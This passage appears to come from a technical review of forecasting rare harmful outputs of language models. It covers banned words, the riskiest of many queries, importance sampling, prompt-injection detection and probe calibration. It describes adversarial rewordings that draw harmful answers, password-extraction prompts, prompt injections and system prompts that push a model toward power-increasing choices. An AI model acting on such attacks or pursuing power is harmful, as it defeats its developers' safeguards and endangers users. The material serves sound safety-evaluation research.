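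Longer conversations need to be tested separately, because an answer that survives one objection may not survive the next. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), Au and Noronha challenged models with philosophical arguments. Of the four models they tested further, Nemotron 3 Super gave way least often after one argument, but its position worsened most often when the pressure continued. This is partly because a model that has held firm has more room to worsen.

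## Forecasting forbidden and rare outputs and the effect of adversarial prompts

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the dangerous answer is a competing candidate that the model did not output. That answer may have a probability of one in a million or less, so a few hundred samples are unlikely to reveal it. A developer also has to plan for the worst of perhaps billions of prompts, some of them written by people trying to elicit that answer.

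### Forbidding a word

A forbidden word is a convenient test case, because the researcher can name the unwanted output in advance and measure its probability directly. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that call for one particular word, such as "The capital of France is". The model received each prompt once on its own and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana calls the word's probability without the instruction its semantic pressure:

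P₀ = Σ_v P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The sum covers the word's spellings v, with and without capitals and a leading space. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Paris" counts but "Parisian" does not. P₀ measures how likely the word was before the instruction discouraged it.

Rana then drew 16 answers per prompt with the instruction in place, at a temperature of 1. (After finding errors in the first version of the paper, Rana reran every experiment. These are the corrected results.)

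| Pressure P₀ | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

The fitted curve is

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

which gives 6% at a pressure of 0.1 and 39% at 0.9. It forecasts average rates well but single answers poorly. On a scale where 0 is no better than giving every prompt the overall average and 1 is perfect, it scores 0.165.

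One reason is that the same instruction suppresses the forbidden word much more on some prompts than on others. Among the prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the model's greedy answer contained the word on 438 (failures) and avoided it on 465 (successes). Without the instruction, the word's average probability was almost the same in both groups, at 0.94 and 0.93. With the instruction, it fell to 0.86 in the failures and 0.22 in the successes, which are drops of about 0.9 and 3.9 in log-odds. Sorting prompts by outcome guarantees some difference of this kind, but the starting probabilities were too similar to distinguish the two groups.

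Naming the word sometimes raised its probability instead of lowering it, in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a related effect inside Claude models. When instructions told the models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated text, the concept appeared in the Jacobian lens more often than when the instructions did not mention it, though less often than when the instructions told the models to think about it.

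Rana also used the logit lens to follow the forbidden word through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The word's probability stayed near zero until layer 22 and then climbed, even under the instruction. In successes it peaked near layer 25 and fell, while in failures it kept rising to the end. Activation patching supports this timing. In the successes, replacing the answer-slot vector with the one from the run without the instruction raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 after layer 25, compared with 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after layer 27. A patch at the last layer always undoes the whole effect, so the last two layers must apply most of the suppression.

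This leaves little room for an early warning, because the forbidden word is strong at layer 25 in both failures and successes, and two layers later the output scores already show which answer the model will give. Attention doesn't give an earlier sign either, since the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. A forecaster who can run the prompt with the instruction is better off reading the word's new probability. P₀ is useful before the instruction is added, for example to estimate how often a ban on a word will fail across many prompts.

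### Extrapolating to the riskiest query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed the problem of scale. An evaluation may contain a thousand queries and a deployment billions, so the worst query may appear only after release. Their method starts from the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that one query, sampled once, produces a specified behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 0.01 and one in a billion will probably both look safe after one draw, but the first is much closer to failure. The method converts each p into a score:

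score = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million, 4.6 for 0.01 and 0.7 for 0.5. The outer logarithm maps these values onto the whole number line, so a forecast can extend a straight line without producing a probability above 1.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high values, explains why a straight line might work. For many distributions, the share S of values above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, which means that

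log S = a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose an evaluation has 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.01 and the tenth highest is 0.00028, which correspond to scores of −1.53 and −2.10. We estimate that about 1 in 1,000 queries of this kind would exceed the top score and about 1 in 100 would exceed the tenth highest. If all ten scores lie exactly on a line, its slope is a = −4 and its intercept is b = −13.02.

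| Share of queries above this level | Score | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | −2.10 | 8.19 | 0.00028 |
| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | −1.53 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.95 | 2.59 | 0.075 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.38 | 1.46 | 0.23 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by 1.78. With one draw per query, this evaluation would show no failures about 98% of the time, yet the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour in almost one in four attempts. The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which ten scores determine only roughly. If the line still passed through the top score but had a slope of −3 or −6, the riskiest query's probability of producing the behaviour would be 0.37 or 0.12, respectively.

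The main tests concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries. They based each forecast on a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked it against a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

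| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure with one draw per query, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate and occasionally far off. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

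These tests measured the probability of one fixed text or a key word within it. This takes a single pass to compute but misses other ways of conveying the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for the key word. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases.

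They also forecast whether any of up to 90,000 ordinary system prompts, which set a model's role, would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned option on multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its own power. The average error in the highest probability of such a choice was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. The method's advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18, where no prompt in the evaluation had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

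### When new queries differ from the old ones

The extrapolation assumes that future queries are random draws from the same source as the evaluation queries. Even when this is true, a small evaluation can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query, and a line fitted to the scores of the common queries gives no information about how dangerous the rare ones are. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built such a case with a model instructed never to reveal a password. Especially effective prompts made up 0.32% of the total. An evaluation of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

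The same failure occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that forecasts were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that sampling noise usually makes the fitted line too steep, which leads to overestimates when the tail is straight. If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, or come from a kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks, the forecast will be too low.

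Forecasts get worse when the source of queries changes. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line only to the mildest family of password prompts and tested it on the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest queries, if the deployment is large enough. Checking that evaluation and deployment queries look alike on average therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecast will hold.

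The forecast assumes that deployment queries come from the same source as the evaluation queries, and an adversary can deliberately break that assumption. The method can account for someone who sends more queries of the same kind by increasing n. An adaptive adversary, however, learns from each refusal and changes the kind of query, so later queries come from a source that the evaluation never sampled. Successful queries can also spread. In the worked example, a query with an elicitation probability of 0.23 is a one-in-100,000 event until someone publishes it. If 1,000 people then copy it, the model will produce the unwanted behaviour about 230 times. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the source of queries, but they suggest updating the forecast during deployment as new queries arrive.

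Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training that barely changes the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets. The training needs samples of the queries that will matter later, so it does not solve the problem of adversaries inventing new kinds of queries.

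### Outputs too rare to sample

An extrapolation also needs accurate elicitation probabilities to start from, and sampling is a slow way to measure small ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal vectors so that it produced harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change:

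estimate = average of [P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)] × (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.1. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. If each counts as 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. The original model would probably produce no harmful answer in 500 draws. In tests on five models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A second model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and its errors limit how low the estimates can usefully go. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone will produce an estimate of about 0.0001.

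These estimates show how much the wording of a request can matter. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective at drawing harmful answers. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. The log-odds of a safe answer fell from about 13.9 to 1.5. Choosing the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect, but someone looking for a harmful answer would make the same choice.

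Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. A random split would put rewordings of almost every request in both groups, so the result is better evidence for forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests than about new requests.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an earlier study of how often a random input would make a model produce a given token. It covers tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens.

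Their simplest method resembles the random-shift formula for paraphrases. It fits a bell curve to the target token's logit minus the highest logit, and uses the curve to estimate how often this difference is positive. It barely beat the best constant guess. Small errors in the fitted curve cause large errors in the estimated probability far from the centre. If a token trails by 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives it a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Raising the standard deviation to 2.2 makes that almost ten times as high.

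A better method splits each final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best. It searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects its estimate for the bias this introduces.

That ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite at zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a measure that can handle zeros. They also proposed a new method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

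P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K)

Here s is the rare token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, and the levels L₁ to L_K rise towards zero. At each level, the method keeps the internal vectors that pass, makes varied copies of them and continues to the next level. Nine steps with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of one in a billion.

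Its estimates were less biased than those from recombined vectors, but more scattered. The recombined vectors tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent. When the measure penalized underestimates severely, this bias helped and reversed the ranking of the two methods. Someone checking for catastrophic outputs might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar techniques to complete texts instead of single tokens.

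### Recognising an attack and forecasting its success

A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect injections from tuned-lens trajectories. They fitted an anomaly detector only to the trajectories of ordinary prompts, so it needed no examples of attacks. On five tasks, it separated ordinary prompts from prompts with an injected instruction almost perfectly.

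*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. The logit lens also did well on the five easy tasks, so the trained lens may not be necessary for them. Detection was weak with every lens on tasks that test knowledge. This kind of detector also reacts to anything unusual, which could include a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject.

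The Jacobian lens can give a more specific warning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection" at intermediate layers. This is a single example, and Gurnee and colleagues don't give rates of missed attacks or false alarms for it.

Both kinds of reading require the model to process the adversarial prompt first, so they can only recognise an attack that is already present. They also do not show whether the attack will work, because a model that represents some text as an injection may either ignore it or follow it. To forecast success, a detector would have to separate injections that worked from those that failed. The closest comparison is Rana's experiment, which compared successful and failed bans on a word and found that the layer trajectories separated only just before the answer.

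The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues can forecast how dangerous the worst future attack will be if it comes from the same source as the evaluation queries, but it does not identify the prompt. For a new kind of attack, a refusal's lead over the dangerous answer is only weak evidence of safety, because it shows how large a shift the attack needs without showing whether an attacker can find a prompt that produces it. In Phi-4, rewording one request shifted the lead by more than 12, even though the rewordings were not designed to shift it.

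Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of rare outputs over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything a model might receive. Such an estimate could show that a dangerous input exists, but not whether anyone could find it. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. The probability of any particular code is easy to estimate, but finding an input that produces it is practically impossible.

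## Checking whether a forecast works

A forecast that fits the trial questions may still fail on new ones, and a careless test can hide the failure. The same checks apply to every kind of pressure and to forecasts from the output gap, a lens or a probe.

### Setting up the test

Before collecting results, the forecaster should write down the candidates, the pressure and the definition of a flip. In the four-option example, the candidates could be A and B, the pressure could be the objection "I think the answer is B", and a flip could be a final answer of B. Someone who names the rival only after seeing which answer replaced A has used the outcome to make the forecast.

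Thresholds need to be fixed in advance for the same reason. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied how irrelevant details affect a model's confidence. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differed only in a detail with no effect on the answer, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. A problem counted as sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer was at least 0.5 lower in any later version than in the first. They registered this threshold before training a probe to predict sensitivity. For Qwen2.5-7B, 70 of 140 problems were sensitive.

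All versions of a question should go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a probe can score well by recognising a question and repeating its result from the training data. Mishra and colleagues therefore held out one whole problem at a time. Zur and colleagues tested their probes of outcome distributions on other positions in the same texts, which is an easier test. Holding out whole topics is stricter than holding out single problems. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so a probe cannot rely on familiar settings.

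The layer also has to be chosen using only the training data. Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.75 at each of 32 layers, and each measured score has an independent random error of about 0.03. The best layer will then score about 0.81 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Lee found that picking the best layer after the fact had raised a probe's score by about 0.02, and corrected this by choosing the layer within each set of training questions.

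### A plain baseline and a new kind of pressure

A probe is worth the effort only if it beats a forecast from the output gap. Both need to be fitted to the same training questions, because otherwise the probe has an advantage unrelated to internal vectors. Mishra and colleagues came close to this comparison by fitting a classifier to the entropy of the next token. It reached an AUROC of 0.727, against 0.760 for their probe. They repeatedly drew problems at random, scored both forecasts on each draw, and concluded that the two performed about equally well.

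The figure of 0.760 also overstates how well the probe forecasts. It comes from the best-scoring layer, and the probe uses the average of the internal vectors from all four versions of a problem, including the altered ones. A forecaster who has seen only one version would have to use the other probe, which scored 0.747.

The better method can depend on which errors are being studied. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token was better than a probe at separating uncertain errors from confident ones, but the probe was better once the comparison included questions that the models declined to answer.

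A forecast should also be tested on a kind of pressure that was not used in training. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tested whether probes trained under ordinary conditions could detect an AI agent's mistakes in using external programs. In an adversarial condition called system override, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B was 0.431, which is worse than guessing, while the entropy of the tokens in the agent's commands still achieved an AUROC of 0.758. The output gap can also fail when the kind of pressure changes. Yao and colleagues found that it predicted flips well when the user's opinion came before the question, but that for some models it was useless after an objection that named another answer.

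Researchers should report results separately for each kind of change. Mishra and colleagues tested a probe with fixed weights on 15 new problems and got an AUROC of 0.820 overall, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail. The overall figure can be higher because a probe can score well by recognising which type of detail usually causes trouble. All these figures are rough because the test used only 15 problems.

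### Ranking and calibration

A forecast has to rank items correctly and be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the actual rates. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, point out that a forecast can do either one well and the other badly. A forecaster who gives every item the average rate is well calibrated but cannot say which items will flip. Halving all the probabilities of a good forecast would make it poorly calibrated without changing its ranking.

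Suppose a forecaster sorts 100 questions into three bands by gap and then applies the pressure.

| Gap | Items | Forecast flip rate | Expected flips | Actual flips | Actual flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 40% | 12 | 13 | 43% |
| Middle | 40 | 15% | 6 | 6 | 15% |
| Large | 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 3 | 10% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a flip counts as 1 and no flip as 0. Lower is better. The three bands contribute

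small: 13 × 0.60² + 17 × 0.40² = 7.40

middle: 6 × 0.85² + 34 × 0.15² = 5.10

large: 3 × 0.98² + 27 × 0.02² = 2.89

The total is 15.39, so the Brier score is 0.154. Always forecasting the base rate of 22% would give a score of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The forecast has an AUROC of 0.70, and its probabilities are off by only 3.4 percentage points on average.

Firmly held answers flip five times as often as the forecast predicts, even though it looks useful by all these measures. An operator who relied on the 2% figure for 10,000 such answers would expect 200 flips and get about 1,000. Replacing 2% with the correct 10% would improve the overall Brier score only from 0.154 to 0.152. It would not change the AUROC, because the bands would stay in the same order. To find the error, one has to compare the forecast and actual rates within each band.

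Three flips among 30 items are too few to measure the true flip rate precisely. If the true rate were 2%, as forecast, three or more flips would happen only about 2% of the time, so the forecast is probably too low. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 27%. With 30 flips among 300 items, it would narrow to about 7% to 14%. A test therefore needs many more firmly held answers, and a random sample of questions may not contain enough of them.

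Readers also need the base rate to interpret a published Brier score. Mishra and colleagues report 0.204 for their probe and 0.214 for the entropy classifier. About half of their problems were sensitive, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.25. The entropy classifier, which uses no internal vectors, achieved most of the probe's improvement over that baseline.

### Whether layer trajectories beat the final probabilities

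Most studies of this question predict whether an answer is right, not whether it will change. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, in all four versions of one of Mishra and colleagues' problems, but the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 lower when the floor area was 80 square metres than when it was 10. A perfect forecast of correctness would have missed this instability. Studies of correctness can show that trajectories contain information missing from the final probabilities, but they cannot show that this information is about whether an answer will change.

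*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At every layer, the researchers recorded the entropy, the rank and log-probability of the token the model went on to write, and whether that token was among the most probable. A classifier trained on all these measurements predicted whether the model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Using the tuned lens instead did not improve the predictions.

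The main comparison was with asking the model how confident it was, which is a weak baseline. In a further test, a classifier trained on all the layers except the last beat one trained on the last layer alone, for all six models. However, the first classifier had many times more inputs, and neither was given the gap between the top two candidates. A classifier given all the layers relied most on the final layer's entropy and log-probability.

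Eusebi and colleagues made a more direct comparison with the final probabilities. They tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions. Their method follows the vectors m₁, m₂, … that the multi-layer perceptrons add at the answer slot, and their running sum s_ℓ. It describes this path with eleven geometric features per layer. One example is

coherence = ‖s_ℓ‖ / (‖m₁‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

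which is 1 if every layer pushes in the same direction and close to 0 if the pushes cancel. Other features measure sharp turns and how far each push points towards the end of the path. Two of the eleven are numerically identical, and another is one minus a fourth, so nine carry separate information.

A linear classifier combined these features with the probability of the chosen letter. To score the classifier, Eusebi and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence, computed the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaged these rates. A random ranking would get a score equal to the model's overall error rate. The table gives the MMLU scores in per cent; lower is better.

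| Model | Probability of the chosen letter | With trajectory features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 11.6 | 11.8 |

The features helped in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, mostly where the probability alone ranked answers badly. But the baseline was the raw probability, while the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled questions for the same model and task. A fairer baseline would have been a classifier trained on only the four final probabilities. If a model tends to choose D when it is unsure, for example, that classifier could learn to score D answers lower.

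The results for answers with similar confidence are stronger evidence. Within nearly every band of confidence, the features separated right answers from wrong ones better than the remaining differences in probability did. The features worked less well on new tasks, where they beat the raw probability in only some combinations. They also describe the shape of the path without identifying any competing answer, so the gains do not show that an early lead for B matters.

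In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) gave models 6,084 true or false statements and recorded the logit-lens scores of named candidate answers, such as "True", "Yes", "False" and "No", at each layer. They trained classifiers on these scores and tested each one on a topic it had not seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B's own answers were right 90.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 90.7% of the time. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 50.8% and 73.9%.

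The gap between the two groups of words was narrower when the model was wrong, as one would expect if close competition between answers causes errors. But Lee and Yoshinaga did not test a classifier on the final layer's scores alone. The small model may favour one word, in which case moving the cut-off between "True" and "False" might have fixed many of its errors. Hu and colleagues, who predicted human responses from layer trajectories, did control for several quantities from the final layer.

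A trajectory can also run from one step of written reasoning to the next. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used changes in the internal vectors between steps to predict whether the final answer would be right. The AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.765 for features from the logit lens. Both figures are for the best layer. The logit-lens features included entropy and the rank of a token that marks the answer, but not the gap between candidate answers.

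*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.815 for layer trajectories and 0.778 for the final probability, based on 32,453 tokens. This apparent gain comes from information that a forecaster would not have, because the trajectories follow the rank of the correct next token. The final rank of that token would by itself reveal whether the model's top prediction matched it. Rathi also fitted the feature weights on the full set of texts, so the comparison is not a test on new data.

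Trajectories probably add some information about errors, especially for models with unreliable confidence. None of these studies tests whether trajectories improve a forecast of flips that already uses a fitted output gap.

### What a probe may be reading

A basic control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this on a three-class task with 13 models. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels, and averaged 0.33, which is chance, with the shuffled ones. This rules out a fault in the fitting procedure, but the probe could still be reading something correlated with the label, such as the wording of the question. Training a classifier on only the words of the prompt tests for that.

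Similarity between two directions is harder to interpret than a probe's accuracy. Lee first compared the direction that separates kept from abandoned right answers with the one that separates kept from corrected wrong answers. Their cosine similarity was 0.785, where 1 means the same direction, which suggested a shared tendency to change answers. But the numbers in internal vectors are so strongly correlated with one another that shuffled labels also gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9, and Lee withdrew the measurement.

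A similarity score can also look low for reasons unrelated to the question. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared internal vectors from sycophantic and factual agreement and found a similarity of 0.153. Random splits of the same data gave only 0.317, so 0.153 has to be compared with that rather than with 1. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a version of cosine similarity that accounts for correlations in the data. This measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would work on another kind of data.

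*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends two controls for experiments that change a model's internal vectors. Fitting on shuffled labels tests whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect. Using a random direction with the same statistical properties as real internal vectors tests whether almost any change of that kind would produce the same effect.

A probe may also be picking up how hard the question is instead of a rival answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used models' internal vectors, taken before the models had written anything, to predict whether they would answer correctly. A probe trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, but it could have done so partly by detecting hard questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding internal vectors to a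 forecast of correctness that already used the question's category and features of the prompt improved it by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise.

Comparing answers to the same question keeps difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired right and wrong answers and used a probe to read the model's internal vectors before either text had stated its answer. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and features of the question. But in a second set of pairs, the right answer usually appeared later in the text than the wrong one, so the probe may have been measuring how far the solution had progressed.

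For flips, the forecaster can keep the question fixed and change which rival answer the user suggests. In the four-option example, a forecast based on the competition between answers should predict that suggesting B will flip the model's answer more often than suggesting D, while a forecast based on the question's difficulty would give both suggestions the same chance.

### From short answers to long reasoning

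Much of the evidence comes from small models that answer multiple-choice questions with one letter. Yao and colleagues state that their method does not cover models that reason before answering. One of Lee's experiments shows how much reasoning can matter. Lee trained a probe only on wrong answers, to predict which ones the model would correct after an objection, and then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon.

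This probe improved on confidence in all three models tested when replies were short, by up to 0.08 in AUROC, but in none of them when replies could run to 1,024 tokens. Lee had read the internal vectors before the reply began, so they were the same in both cases, and the difference came from the model's reasoning after that point.

Probes on longer texts should be compared with a baseline that uses only the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for a probe on a model with 4 billion parameters, which fell to 0.73 after controls. A classifier that used only features of the text reached 0.78, and adding the probe's score raised this by 0.04. The probe's average calibration error was only 0.014, which again shows that calibration and ranking should be reported separately.

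For a model that reasons at length, the share of repeated replies that end in each answer is a more relevant baseline for a flip forecast than the gap at the first token.

### When the scores are unavailable

Some interfaces to closed models return only text, which rules out lenses, probes and direct readings of the gap. A forecaster can still estimate the gap by counting repeated answers, as in the temperature forecasts. If A appears a times and B appears b times, the approximate standard error of this estimate is

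standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

With 70 As and 26 Bs, the estimated gap of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.23. With 14 As and 5 Bs, the standard error is 0.52, too large to distinguish a close contest from a moderate lead.

Sampling is much worse at measuring large leads. If all 100 sampled answers are A, the other answers could still have a combined probability of up to 3%, so the forecaster can only conclude that A leads by at least 3.5. Ruling out leads below 7 would take about 3,300 identical answers. For one-token answers, a higher temperature helps if the interface allows it. At a temperature of 2, every gap is half as large as at 1, so 100 identical answers imply a lead of at least 7 at a temperature of 1.

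The forecaster should use one set of sampled answers to sort the questions into bands and a separate set to measure the baseline before the pressure. Ten identical answers can be partly luck. If the same ten were also used as the baseline, a return to the model's usual mix of answers would look like an effect of the pressure.

Agreement between repeated samples can predict nearly as well as token probabilities. In the system override test, where the probe failed, a measure based on this agreement reached an AUROC of 0.730, against 0.758 for entropy. Asking the model for its confidence is less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that this gave AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.63 on MMLU, although on TriviaQA it worked almost as well as the logit lens for two of the six models.

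An open model might also stand in for a closed one. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that almost all of the calibration it measured in pairs of models was shared, which would be expected if the same questions are hard for both. Stability is less clearly shared. Mishra and colleagues found that Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 physics problems and Llama on 32. Of these, 25 problems were on both lists, compared with 16 expected by chance. Using Llama's results to predict Qwen's would therefore have worked better than chance, but would have missed 45 of the 70 problems.
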